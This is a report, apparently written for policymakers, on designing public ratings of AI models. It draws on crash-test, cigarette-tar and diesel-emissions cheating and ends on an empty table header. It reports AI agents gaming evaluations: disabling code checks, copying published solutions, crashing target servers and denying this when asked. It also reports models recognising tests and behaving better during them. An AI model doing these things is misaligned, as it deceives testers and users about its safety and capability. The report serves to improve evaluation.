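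A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it can make a slow but able model look incapable. But a cap can also keep a test useful. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens in one series of cyber tests so that it could compare them. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the models succeeded so often without the cap that AISI could not have calculated the length of task they could handle.

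Changing the token budget can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks with one million tokens and 70% with ten million, while model B solves 55% and 60%. B leads on the small budget and A on the large one. The tester should publish both results along with the cost of each, because using ten times as many tokens can cost roughly ten times as much.

Wording also affects results, as it did in CAISI's maths tests of GLM-5.2. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with a genuine fault, such as a connection timeout, but failed when the same request was reworded. Testers of models that answer questions about pictures have to consider even the labels on multiple-choice options and the punctuation between them. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tries to separate these effects statistically. Testers can reduce the problem by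 wording each task in several ways and averaging the results.

Dividing control of the test conditions as crash tests do works fairly well for a consumer rating. The tester fixes the task, the wording and any outside materials, and the product runs with its own instructions, tools and default settings. A study of capability needs different choices about these conditions.

| Setting | Consumer rating | Capability study |
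| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffold | Whatever comes with the product | The best the tester can find for each model |
| Token budget | Whatever the product allows an ordinary user | Several budgets, rising until scores level off |
| Prompt | Several wordings that ordinary users might choose, the same for all products | Tuned for each model, with equal effort |
| Reasoning effort | The default | The highest available |

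A tester must not tune its set-up on the tasks that will count towards the score, or it may find settings that suit only those tasks. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five tasks for first experiments, then using 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 285 tasks, this would leave only about 57 to 86 for the final score, too few for a ranking to separate close rivals. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a rating scheme would do better to write a small, separate set of tasks for tuning.

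### Marking the answers

Software can mark some answers exactly, by checking a sum or running repaired code. Marking advice to a tenant takes more judgement. NAAIMES accepts AI judges for such work if they follow a detailed mark scheme and people check a representative sample of their marks. Developers would have good reason to object if a rival's model marked their own model's answers, so the tester could use AI judges from several developers and ask people to settle disagreements.

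Because models are inconsistent, the tester also has to decide how to combine repeated attempts. Suppose two models each have an average success rate of 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. After five attempts at each task, their expected scores would be:

| What the tester counts | Always solves the same half | Even chance on every task |
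| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 50% | 97% |
| Tasks solved every time | 50% | 3% |

The average score suits someone who asks once and uses the answer. The share of tasks solved at least once suits a security agency, because an attacker can keep trying. The share solved every time is more relevant to an office that wants an agent to process invoices unattended.

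Researchers at Princeton University argue that testers should report consistency as well as accuracy. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that models released between early 2024 and late 2025 had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They also object to counting every failure equally. A simple pass-or-fail system would take one mark from an agent that returns a report in the wrong format and one mark from an agent that deletes a customer database, so the tester should record serious failures separately.

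### Checking how an agent got its result

An agent with tools can reach the right final result without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes cases that CAISI's researchers found in the records of the centre's past tests. Some models looked up published solutions on the internet or found a later version of a program in which someone had already fixed the bug. Others disabled the checks meant to test their code. In one cyber test, models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the security flaw that the task was about, and the automatic marker counted this as a success.

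CAISI found that this cheating produced a successful result in 0.1% to 0.3% of records on two public benchmarks, but in 4.8% on its internal cyber test. It treats these figures as minimums. A rate of 4.8% is enough to change a ranking, since it could put a model that cheats nearly five points ahead of an equally able one that follows the rules. The model's intent doesn't matter. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model broke an explicit rule.

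The problem may grow as models improve. The same page cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable ones generally cheated more. In 2026 AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber exercises and found that every one tried to cheat, according to CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so testers can't rely on a model's own account.

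The tester has to read the transcript, which records each command the agent gave and the result. Reading every transcript by hand would take too long, so CAISI uses several AI reviewers and has people check the cases they flag. CAISI found that the reviewers worked better when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for. Transcripts can also show that a model failed unfairly, for instance because a tool broke.

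Closing loopholes before the test is better still. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved websites, because it had seen models use the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. It also rewrote some of its instructions, which had told models not to look up further information about a security flaw, even though CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and read the affected program. The new rule allows this, but an agent must use the specified flaw to pass. Testers also need to agree on such rules if they want to compare results. CAISI discovered that it had been allowing internet access on a popular software benchmark when other evaluators had not.

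The tester must decide in advance how to score tasks on which it catches a model cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on ten and fails the other 40. If the tester doesn't notice the cheating, the model scores 60%. If the tester discards the ten tasks, the score is 50 out of 90, or about 56%. If it marks them as failures, the score is 50%. Discarding them inflates the score, because the model probably cheated on tasks it couldn't otherwise do.

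### How many tasks are enough

A score from a limited number of tasks includes some luck. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error. For a model that succeeds half the time on 285 tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 285) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a measured score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 56%.

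Comparing two models is harder, because both scores contain errors. If each model gets its own 285 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.2 points. A tester using the usual 5% significance level would then detect a real gap of 5 points only about 22% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the number of tasks for each model must be about

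(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and each 0.25 is the variance (the square of the typical spread) of one model's result on one task.

A comparison of two models is much more reliable when both do the same tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares this to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment. An unusually hard task usually lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

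As an invented example, suppose both models solve 37.5% of the tasks and both fail another 37.5%. Model A alone solves 15%, and model B alone solves 10%. A's total is 52.5% and B's is 47.5%, so the gap is still 5 points. But only the 25% of tasks on which they disagree affect it. The variance of the gap on each task is

0.25 − 0.05² = 0.2475,

compared with 0.5 when the tasks are different. The tester now needs about 780 tasks instead of 1,570 for each model. The saving is smaller if the models disagree more often.

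Repeating runs reduces a different kind of luck, the variation in one model's answers to the same task. Suppose this accounts for 0.10 of each model's variance. Of the 0.2475 above, 0.20 then comes from variation between runs and 0.0475 from tasks that suit one model better than the other. With five runs of each task, the variance falls to

0.0475 + (0.20 ÷ 5) = 0.0875,

and the tester needs only about 275 tasks.

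| Design | Tasks needed | Attempts by each model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different tasks, one run | 1,570 for each model | 1,570 |
| Different tasks, five runs | 1,070 for each model | 5,350 |
| Same tasks, one run | 780 | 780 |
| Same tasks, five runs | 275 | 1,375 |

So the original 285 tasks would be just enough in this example if both models attempted each one five times. This would take more computing time than running 780 tasks once, but it may be the better design if the tester has to pay an expert for a day's work on each new task. Even with unlimited repeat runs, the tester would need about 150 tasks, because repetition can't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks.

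AI 800-3 similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all tasks of that kind. With five runs of 285 tasks and the variances above, the standard error is about 0.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.4 for generalized accuracy. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly across all tasks of that kind. A tenant wants to know how well a model answers tenancy questions in general, so a public rating should normally use the larger standard error.

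The best mix of tasks and runs varies with the subject. NIST compared two sets of puzzles on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On puzzles about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each puzzle but did much better on some than on others, so a tester would gain more from adding puzzles. On logic problems, the models were less consistent on each problem, so extra runs would help more. NIST separated these effects with a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method often gives smaller margins of error, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

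All these figures assume that the tasks are independent. If the tester writes five questions about each of 57 leases, a chatbot that misinterprets one lease may get all five wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.25 between answers about the same lease, the 285 questions provide only about as much information as 142 independent ones.

### Committing to the plan

A tester that chooses which result to emphasize after seeing them all can find a difference where none exists. Suppose two products are equally good, and the tester compares them on five separate sets of tasks with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

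NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which means fixing the plan before collecting any data. In its version, the testers also draft the results report and have it approved before they start work on the model. For a public rating, the plan should specify the product versions, tasks, settings, number of runs and marking rules. It should also specify how testers will treat refusals and cheating, and how large a gap must be to count as a difference.

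A tester can keep its tasks secret and still let others verify later that it didn't swap any after seeing the scores. Before testing begins, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. When the tester later releases the tasks or shows them to an auditor, anyone with the file can recompute the code and compare it with the published one.

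Even a good plan will need corrections, because software crashes and some tasks turn out to have two right answers. NAAIMES advises testers to begin with small trial runs, number each version of the test and keep complete records of settings and answers. A ranking also requires that any correction apply to every product, including those that had already passed the faulty task. Otherwise, developers with more staff to search their failures for faulty tasks will get more marks back.

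## Products tuned to the test or able to recognise it

A tester can get a genuine copy of a product, set it sensible tasks, mark them fairly and still publish a misleading score. The maker may have improved the product only in ways the test covers. The test may no longer reflect much of how people use the product. Or the product may behave differently when someone is testing it. All three problems look like a good score in a table of results, but each needs a different remedy.

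### Crash protection on one side only

At first, IIHS ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no front passenger. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 carmakers then made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those earned a good rating afterwards. To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger side at 40 miles per hour. Only the 2016 Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

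In the RAV4, the damaged structure came as much as 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and a door opened. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had different structures on the two sides. But the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical and still had substantially more intrusion into the cabin on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the difference.

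Some of this difference is unintentional, because the mounts for the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's side, but incentives probably mattered too. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Testers in right-hand-drive countries run that test on the side where their drivers sit, whereas only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Carmakers had apparently strengthened the sides they expected to be tested.

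IIHS responded by rating the passenger's side too, starting in 2017. The new test is nearly identical to the driver-side one, with a second dummy in the passenger seat (The Auto Channel, *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars*, 2017). For 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable result in it to win IIHS's top award. In a new round of tests that April, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating (FenderBender, 2018). The extra test requires wrecking another car of each model, and the two tests together still cover only two corners of the vehicle.

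Products can score poorly on a changed test because it is harder, even if their makers hadn't tuned them to the old one. When IIHS introduced a tougher side test in 2021, only one of 20 small SUVs earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021). The crash was more severe, so even a car that wasn't tuned to the old test could do worse. To detect tuning, a tester should change what the test covers but keep the difficulty about the same, as IIHS did when it repeated its driver-side crash test on the passenger side.

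### Training on the test

An AI model can score higher on a test if it has already learned from the test's tasks. Developers train models on text that comes largely from the web, where benchmark tasks and their answers circulate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this happens. The training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the answers. Developers may also train a model further on questions that resemble the benchmark's. Some deliberately add test questions to raise their scores.

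The usual defence is to delete copies of test questions before training. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this can leave a lot behind, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and artificially generated examples. These may point a model to the answer even if the exact question was not in its training data.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines how such lookalikes affect scores. The researchers trained models on close equivalents of some benchmark tasks, included about as often as they occur in real training data. Scores rose on those tasks and on other tasks from the same benchmark whose equivalents the models had not seen, but not on related benchmarks. So the models had improved on one benchmark without a matching improvement in the wider skill, much as the RAV4 had improved in one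 kind of crash.

This finding shows a limit to the protection a held-out benchmark gives. If a tester publishes half its tasks and keeps the other half secret, a model trained on tasks resembling the published half may also score too high on the secret half. The tester needs some tasks that test the same skill but come from different writers and take a different form.

A tester can then estimate how much of a score comes from familiarity with the benchmark. Suppose model A scores 80% on a well-known benchmark and 62% on new tasks, while model B scores 75% and 70%. B's fall of 5 points suggests that the new tasks are slightly harder. A fell by 18 points, so the unexplained part is

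(80 − 62) − (75 − 70) = 13 points.

With 300 tasks in each set, the margin of error on this figure is about 10 points either way, or less if the two models tend to fail the same tasks. The 13-point figure is probably not due to luck, but the real figure could be quite small. The new tasks might also happen to include more of a topic that A is bad at. If B had trained on lookalikes too, the calculation would understate the problem.

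The tester can rank the models without settling why A fell further. It can use the results on the new tasks, where B leads, though it will need to write more tasks for the next round. Keeping test material out of training doesn't rule out tuning, because a developer can still try many private variants on a leaderboard and release the one that scores best.

### The cigarette machine

In the 1950s, American cigarette makers advertised the tar content of their brands, measured by whatever method suited them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, tried to replace these claims with one official test. Its laboratory opened in 1967, with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. According to Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, the FTC wanted a fair comparison,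 so that someone who smoked two brands in the same way would get half as much tar from the one with half the rating. It never expected the machine to copy a human smoker, since no two people smoke alike.

Cigarette makers lowered their ratings in several ways, including by putting small holes around the filter so that each puff drew in air as well as smoke. In 1954 the average cigarette sold had a tar rating of 37 milligrams, and by 1981 cigarettes rated at 15 or less made up 56% of the market. But smokers covered some of the holes with their lips and fingers. They also took deeper or more frequent puffs from weaker cigarettes to get the nicotine they wanted, which researchers call compensation.

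The dispute over these ratings peaked with Barclay, a brand that Brown & Williamson launched across the United States in January 1981. Its filter carried air to the mouth through four sealed grooves, separately from the smoke. The FTC's machine held the filter gently enough that the grooves stayed open, and Barclay got a rating of 1 milligram. A smoker's lips could squash the grooves or cover their ends, which cut off the air and let through more smoke.

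Brown & Williamson knew about this before the launch. Kozlowski, Dreschel and colleagues (2005), in *An extremely compatensible cigarette by design*, searched the industry's internal documents and found a December 1978 memo in which the filter's inventor reported "low deliveries on machine smoking and much higher deliveries when people smoke it". A planning paper from March 1980 recommended preparing a response in case critics attacked the product. Four rival companies identified the problem within weeks of the first test sales. Some considered making a similar filter, but Kozlowski and colleagues found no sign that any of them sold one.

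After R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris complained, the FTC asked three outside experts to review the evidence. The experts estimated that Barclay's rating should be 3 to 7 milligrams. The FTC decided in June 1982 to withdraw the official figure, but Brown & Williamson went to court and delayed publication of the decision until April 1983. By then the company had been advertising Barclay as a 1-milligram cigarette for more than two years.

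Brown & Williamson kept using Barclay's 1-milligram figure after the FTC withdrew it, and the FTC sued. The company argued that the whole rating system was misleading, citing a study of 800 people by its own consultant. In that study, cigarettes whose nicotine ratings differed by a factor of seven produced only a 30% to 40% difference in smokers' blood levels of cotinine, a sign of nicotine intake. Judge Gesell, in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1983), accepted that this raised serious questions but kept the system, partly because nobody had shown that a better one was feasible. The same consultant had estimated that testing the brands properly on people would take 40,000 volunteers. Gesell still found the 1-milligram claim deceptive, and an appeal court agreed in 1985.

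A chapter in the National Cancer Institute's 1996 monograph on the test defends it by arguing that changing the machine's settings does not change the order of the brands. That may be true when every brand gets the same change. But smokers change their habits from one brand to the next, and Barclay's filter lost its air supply in the mouth in a way that other filters did not. A test that holds users' behaviour constant can't measure either effect.

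The FTC asked for public comments on compensation in 1983, yet it kept its guidance for another 25 years. It had no agreed replacement, and some evidence at the time suggested that lower tar might have reduced lung cancer deaths. But in 2001 a national panel of scientists concluded that five decades of changes in cigarette design had brought no apparent benefit to public health. The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008 because the ratings were "confusing at best" and likely to mislead, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2008). All four major manufacturers objected. Some proposed adding a disclaimer to the ratings instead, but the FTC doubted this would be enough.

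### Coding scores that lost their meaning

A similar problem arose with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI developers had widely used to show how well their models could program. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model submits a repair, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024. Eighteen months later, the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it.

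The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were holding it back. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working repairs. That comes to

0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 16% of the whole benchmark,

or about 82 tasks. A model that wrote only working code could therefore score as low as 84%, about three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI also concluded that models had increasingly met the problems and solutions during training. Differences between the top models may by then have reflected which of them had seen more of the answers.

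OpenAI sells models that compete on such benchmarks, so it has a stake in which ones the industry uses. But Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended using the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, which according to Tessl has 1,865 tasks and is designed to resist contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

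Even a flawless benchmark of this kind would be a weak guide for many buyers. A company whose programmers maintain payroll software in another language can't learn much from repairs to 12 Python projects. Users may also compensate, as smokers did. If people trust a highly rated chatbot more, they may check its answers less carefully and end up with just as many mistakes in their work.

A rating scheme can reduce these problems by taking its tasks from real use, as with the tenants' questions in the previous section, and drawing a new sample every year or two. It also needs evidence that products with higher scores give better results outside the test. Car testers can check this against crash records. An AI tester could randomly assign differently rated products to a few hundred office workers and check, some weeks later, whose work contained fewer errors. Such a trial would be slow and expensive,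 and its results would apply only to that kind of work. But without one, a tester could publish a meaningless number for years, as the FTC did.

### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

Barclay's filter gave a low reading because of its shape. Volkswagen went further and installed software that detected when a car was being tested, switched the pollution controls fully on for the test, and reduced them in normal driving. According to the violation notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software relied on signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running.

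More laboratory tests of the same kind would never have exposed this. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful air pollutants, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit on the official driving cycle in a laboratory. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and puts the project's value at about $69,000.

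The third car, a BMW X5, met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly rural one. Hills, traffic and driving style all affect emissions, so a bad reading on the road does not by itself prove that a maker cheated, but it does give an investigator a reason to ask the maker for an explanation. The investigation of Volkswagen ended with the company pleading guilty to three felonies. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of cars at about 590,000, the criminal penalty at $2.8 billion and the civil penalties at $1.5 billion.

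A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA warned all carmakers by letter that it might add tests under other conditions drivers could reasonably expect to encounter, and that this could lengthen the approval process (Bunker 2015, in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The letter did not describe the extra tests, so carmakers could not prepare for them.

### Agency names in Tesla's code

In 2022, a hacker known for studying Tesla's software reported that it contained the names of several crash-test programmes, including Euro NCAP and its Australasian counterpart, ANCAP. The hacker suggested that Tesla might be giving testers specially adjusted cars, but did not know whether the names changed anything in the car. Tesla's Model Y had just received the highest overall score under Euro NCAP's newest rules.

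Euro NCAP investigated and found no evidence of cheating. It told CarExpert (2022) that, according to the information it had received, the names only identified the region a car was configured for, because road signs and laws differ between regions. All production cars carried the same code, and ANCAP's name had appeared when the Model Y went on sale in Australasia. The explanation is plausible, but CarExpert reported that Euro NCAP had been unable to verify the code's contents.

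Euro NCAP could not rule out every form of cheating either. Loveday (2022) reports in *Tesla Didn't Likely Use Codes, GPS To Cheat Crash Tests* that Euro NCAP acknowledged a car could use GPS to recognise a test track, and said Tesla "absolutely" denied doing this. Euro NCAP planned to try repeating the tests to see whether the results stayed the same. CarExpert offered to supply ANCAP with a Tesla for a test at a random location, which would be a better check than repeating the test on the same track, because a car that recognised the track would presumably recognise it again.

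### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone writing special software for it, because test questions often differ from what people ask in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The main worry is that a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than it does with the public.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a project with contributors from AISI, reports that frontier models can often recognise when someone is evaluating them. The benchmark measures how reliably each model distinguishes transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and how easy each test is to recognise. Some of the tests appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Li and colleagues calibrate the measurement separately for each model. They also try to even out differences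 between transcripts generated by different models, since a model might otherwise sort them by writing style.

The second measurement may be more useful to a rating scheme, because a tester can replace its most recognisable tests but can do little about a model's general ability to spot them. A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently in it.

A ranking can reverse if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an invented example, a tester measures how often two models give harmful answers, and model A recognises 60% of the test conversations.

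| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers when it recognises a test | 1% | Never recognises one |
| Harmful answers otherwise | 5% | 4% |
| Result in the test | 2.6% | 4% |
| Result in ordinary use | 5% | 4% |

A's test result is (0.6 × 1%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 2.6%, so A looks safer than B although it is more likely to harm its users.

A tester can measure the effect by writing each task in two versions, one that looks like an exam question and one that resembles a real user's message, and assigning the versions at random. Comparing the conversations in which A recognised the test with those in which it didn't is unreliable, because the recognised conversations are probably also the most artificial and may contain more blatant requests. If harmful answers are more common in the realistic version, the tester should base the rating on that version and publish the difference.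 Realistic versions take longer to write, though, and a model may still recognise some of them as tests.

Examining ordinary conversations is the closest equivalent to testing a car on a public road. Users could volunteer theirs, or the developer could let an independent auditor mark a random sample with personal details removed. The tester would then compare the rate of bad answers in these conversations with the rate on test questions about similar topics. The topics have to be similar because harder ones tend to produce more bad answers.

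Rare failures make this expensive. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 1,000 test conversations and 2 of every 1,000 ordinary ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a tester would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

conversations of each kind. People could not mark that many at a reasonable cost, so AI judges would have to do most of the work. Ordinary conversations also contain few serious attempts at crime, which makes them a poor check on safeguards against skilled attackers. And if the developer chooses the sample, the tester again depends on the company it is rating.

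### When nobody meant to cheat

Volkswagen and Brown & Williamson knew what their products were doing. The carmakers in IIHS's passenger-side study broke no rule, and IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more cars quickly. An AI developer may be even less to blame if its software collected a benchmark by accident or its model learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

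Intent should not affect the rating, because a buyer gets the same product whether the maker rigged the score or didn't know it was wrong. US pollution law for heavy-duty engines is similar. Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* defines a defeat device by its effect, as one that makes pollution controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. Exceptions include cases where the official test already substantially covers those conditions. If the EPA investigates a design, the maker must show that it contains no strategy that weakens pollution controls in this way and disclose details including its computer algorithms, according to Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2000).

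An AI developer would find that harder, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a carmaker's engineers can read and explain each rule in the software they wrote. A scheme could instead require the developer to disclose what it knows, including any test material it has found in the training data and any difference it has measured between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

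Penalties should depend on intent. If a scheme punished every developer whose model recognised tests, developers would have a reason to stop looking for the problem or reporting it. It would be fairer to correct the score without blame when a developer discloses the problem, and to penalise only developers that caused it deliberately or hid it. The tester may not be able to tell these cases apart. The memo about Barclay's filter dates from 1978, but the FTC based its 1982 decision on measurements and did not have to prove what the company had known.

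A rating body without legal powers can't fine a maker as Volkswagen was fined. It can withdraw a rating, announce the reason and refuse early ratings for the maker's next products, much as Euro NCAP does with a maker that supplies prototype parts. If the maker keeps advertising the withdrawn score, advertising law may help. *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (Bork, 1985) upheld the finding that the Barclay advertisements were deceptive. But the court sent the order back for changes because it was too broad, barring any tar figure for Barclay that lacked the FTC's approval.

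## Turning scores into a published ranking

A tester that trusts its scores still has to decide how much each test counts, which gaps are large enough to report and what the public will see. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1 May 2026, is a useful example because it reduces nine benchmarks to one number per model, gives an error range for each number, and drew a detailed objection about two weeks later.

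### One number from nine benchmarks

A plain average, the obvious way to combine scores, is unreliable when models have taken different tests. Because of technical problems, CAISI had no score for GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-5.4 mini averages 72.8% on the other eight benchmarks, and V4 averages 72.1% on all nine. Averaging would therefore put GPT-5.4 mini ahead, even though V4 matched or beat it on every benchmark both took. Simulations in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) suggest that averages can go badly wrong when many results are missing and tasks differ widely in difficulty.

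CAISI instead used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400)).

CAISI writes this as p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The version above uses the point scale from CAISI's charts. On that scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of success on any task by ten, and an extra 200 points multiplies them by about three. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

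A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI's calculation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some benchmarks that were not run on V4. The last column below shows the formula's result for a task of difficulty 800, which V4 has an even chance of solving.

| Model | Ability, with 95% interval | Chance of solving the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
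| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

Only the differences between these scores mean anything, because adding 500 points to every ability and difficulty wouldn't change any of the predictions. So a reader can't compare an 800 from May with an 800 from a later calculation unless the tester has tied both scales to the same point, for example by giving one old model the same score each time.

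CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. If only V4's nine benchmarks counted, ARC-AGI-2 would make up a fifth of the result, because it is the only test of abstract reasoning, while each of the three maths benchmarks would make up a fifteenth. Equal weighting is itself a judgment that abstract puzzles matter as much as software engineering, and few buyers would agree.

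A single ability score is also a simplification. GPT-5.5 beat V4 by 34 percentage points on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, but by only 5 on the science benchmark FrontierScience. Task difficulty may explain part of this contrast, but V4 may also be better at science than at programming.

The fitting can also go wrong. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six AI benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. CAISI had 35 models, while exam boards usually have thousands of candidates.

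### Which places are settled

V4 scored 51 points more than GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% margin on that gap is

√(28² + 46²) ≈ 54 points,

so the true gap could be anywhere from about −3 to 105. That range includes zero, so the published figures do not settle which of the two is better. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same rule, treating the order of two models as resolved only when the interval for the gap between them excludes zero. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, with a margin of about 40, so its lead is clear.

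The range for the gap between two models can exclude zero even when the models' own ranges overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use is too strict. If GPT-5.4 mini's margin had been 28 points instead of 46, for example, the two models' ranges would still have overlapped from 772 to 777, but the gap would have been 51 ± 40.

The tester can turn these comparisons into a range of possible places for each model, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) explain in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. Among these four models, GPT-5.5 is first, Opus 4.6 is second, and V4 and GPT-5.4 mini could each be third or fourth. Adding models increases the number of comparisons and so the chance of a false alarm, so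 the tester has to demand stronger evidence for each comparison.

The interval assumes independent errors, but V4 and GPT-5.4 mini were tested on mostly the same tasks, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of only about 0.12 would lift the bottom of the interval above zero. CAISI has the results for each task and could have published an interval for the gap itself.

One common shortcut is to redraw the test results at random many times, rank the models each time and report each model's range of places. This works poorly when models are equally good, because luck puts one of them ahead in the original results and redrawing tends to repeat that luck. In simulations with tied models in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), the shortcut's ranges contained the true places only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges built from pairwise comparisons.

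The margin also depends on what the tester treats as random. Neuhof and Benjamini's first paper examines 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Each model answered 100 questions per subject, each in 100 different wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. Every model had a clear place when the researchers treated each answer as separate evidence, but when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of all the subjects someone might ask about, the places overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Changing the wordings made much less difference.

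CAISI bases its ranking on five subject areas. A margin of error that accounted for a different choice of areas would probably be much wider than 28 points.

With enough questions, even a trivial gap between two models' scores becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin of indifference, within which the tester treats models as equal in practice. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a lead of 3 ± 0.5 counts as a meaningful difference, but a lead of 1 ± 0.5 does not. The tester should fix the margin before seeing the scores, because afterward a developer ranked just below the top would have a reason to argue for a wider one.

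### Two months behind or eight

CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the best American models, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 had looked level with the two-month-old Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts it three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

CAISI's scores show how much the result depends on which benchmarks are selected. The averages below separate V4's three worst benchmarks from the other six.

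| Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
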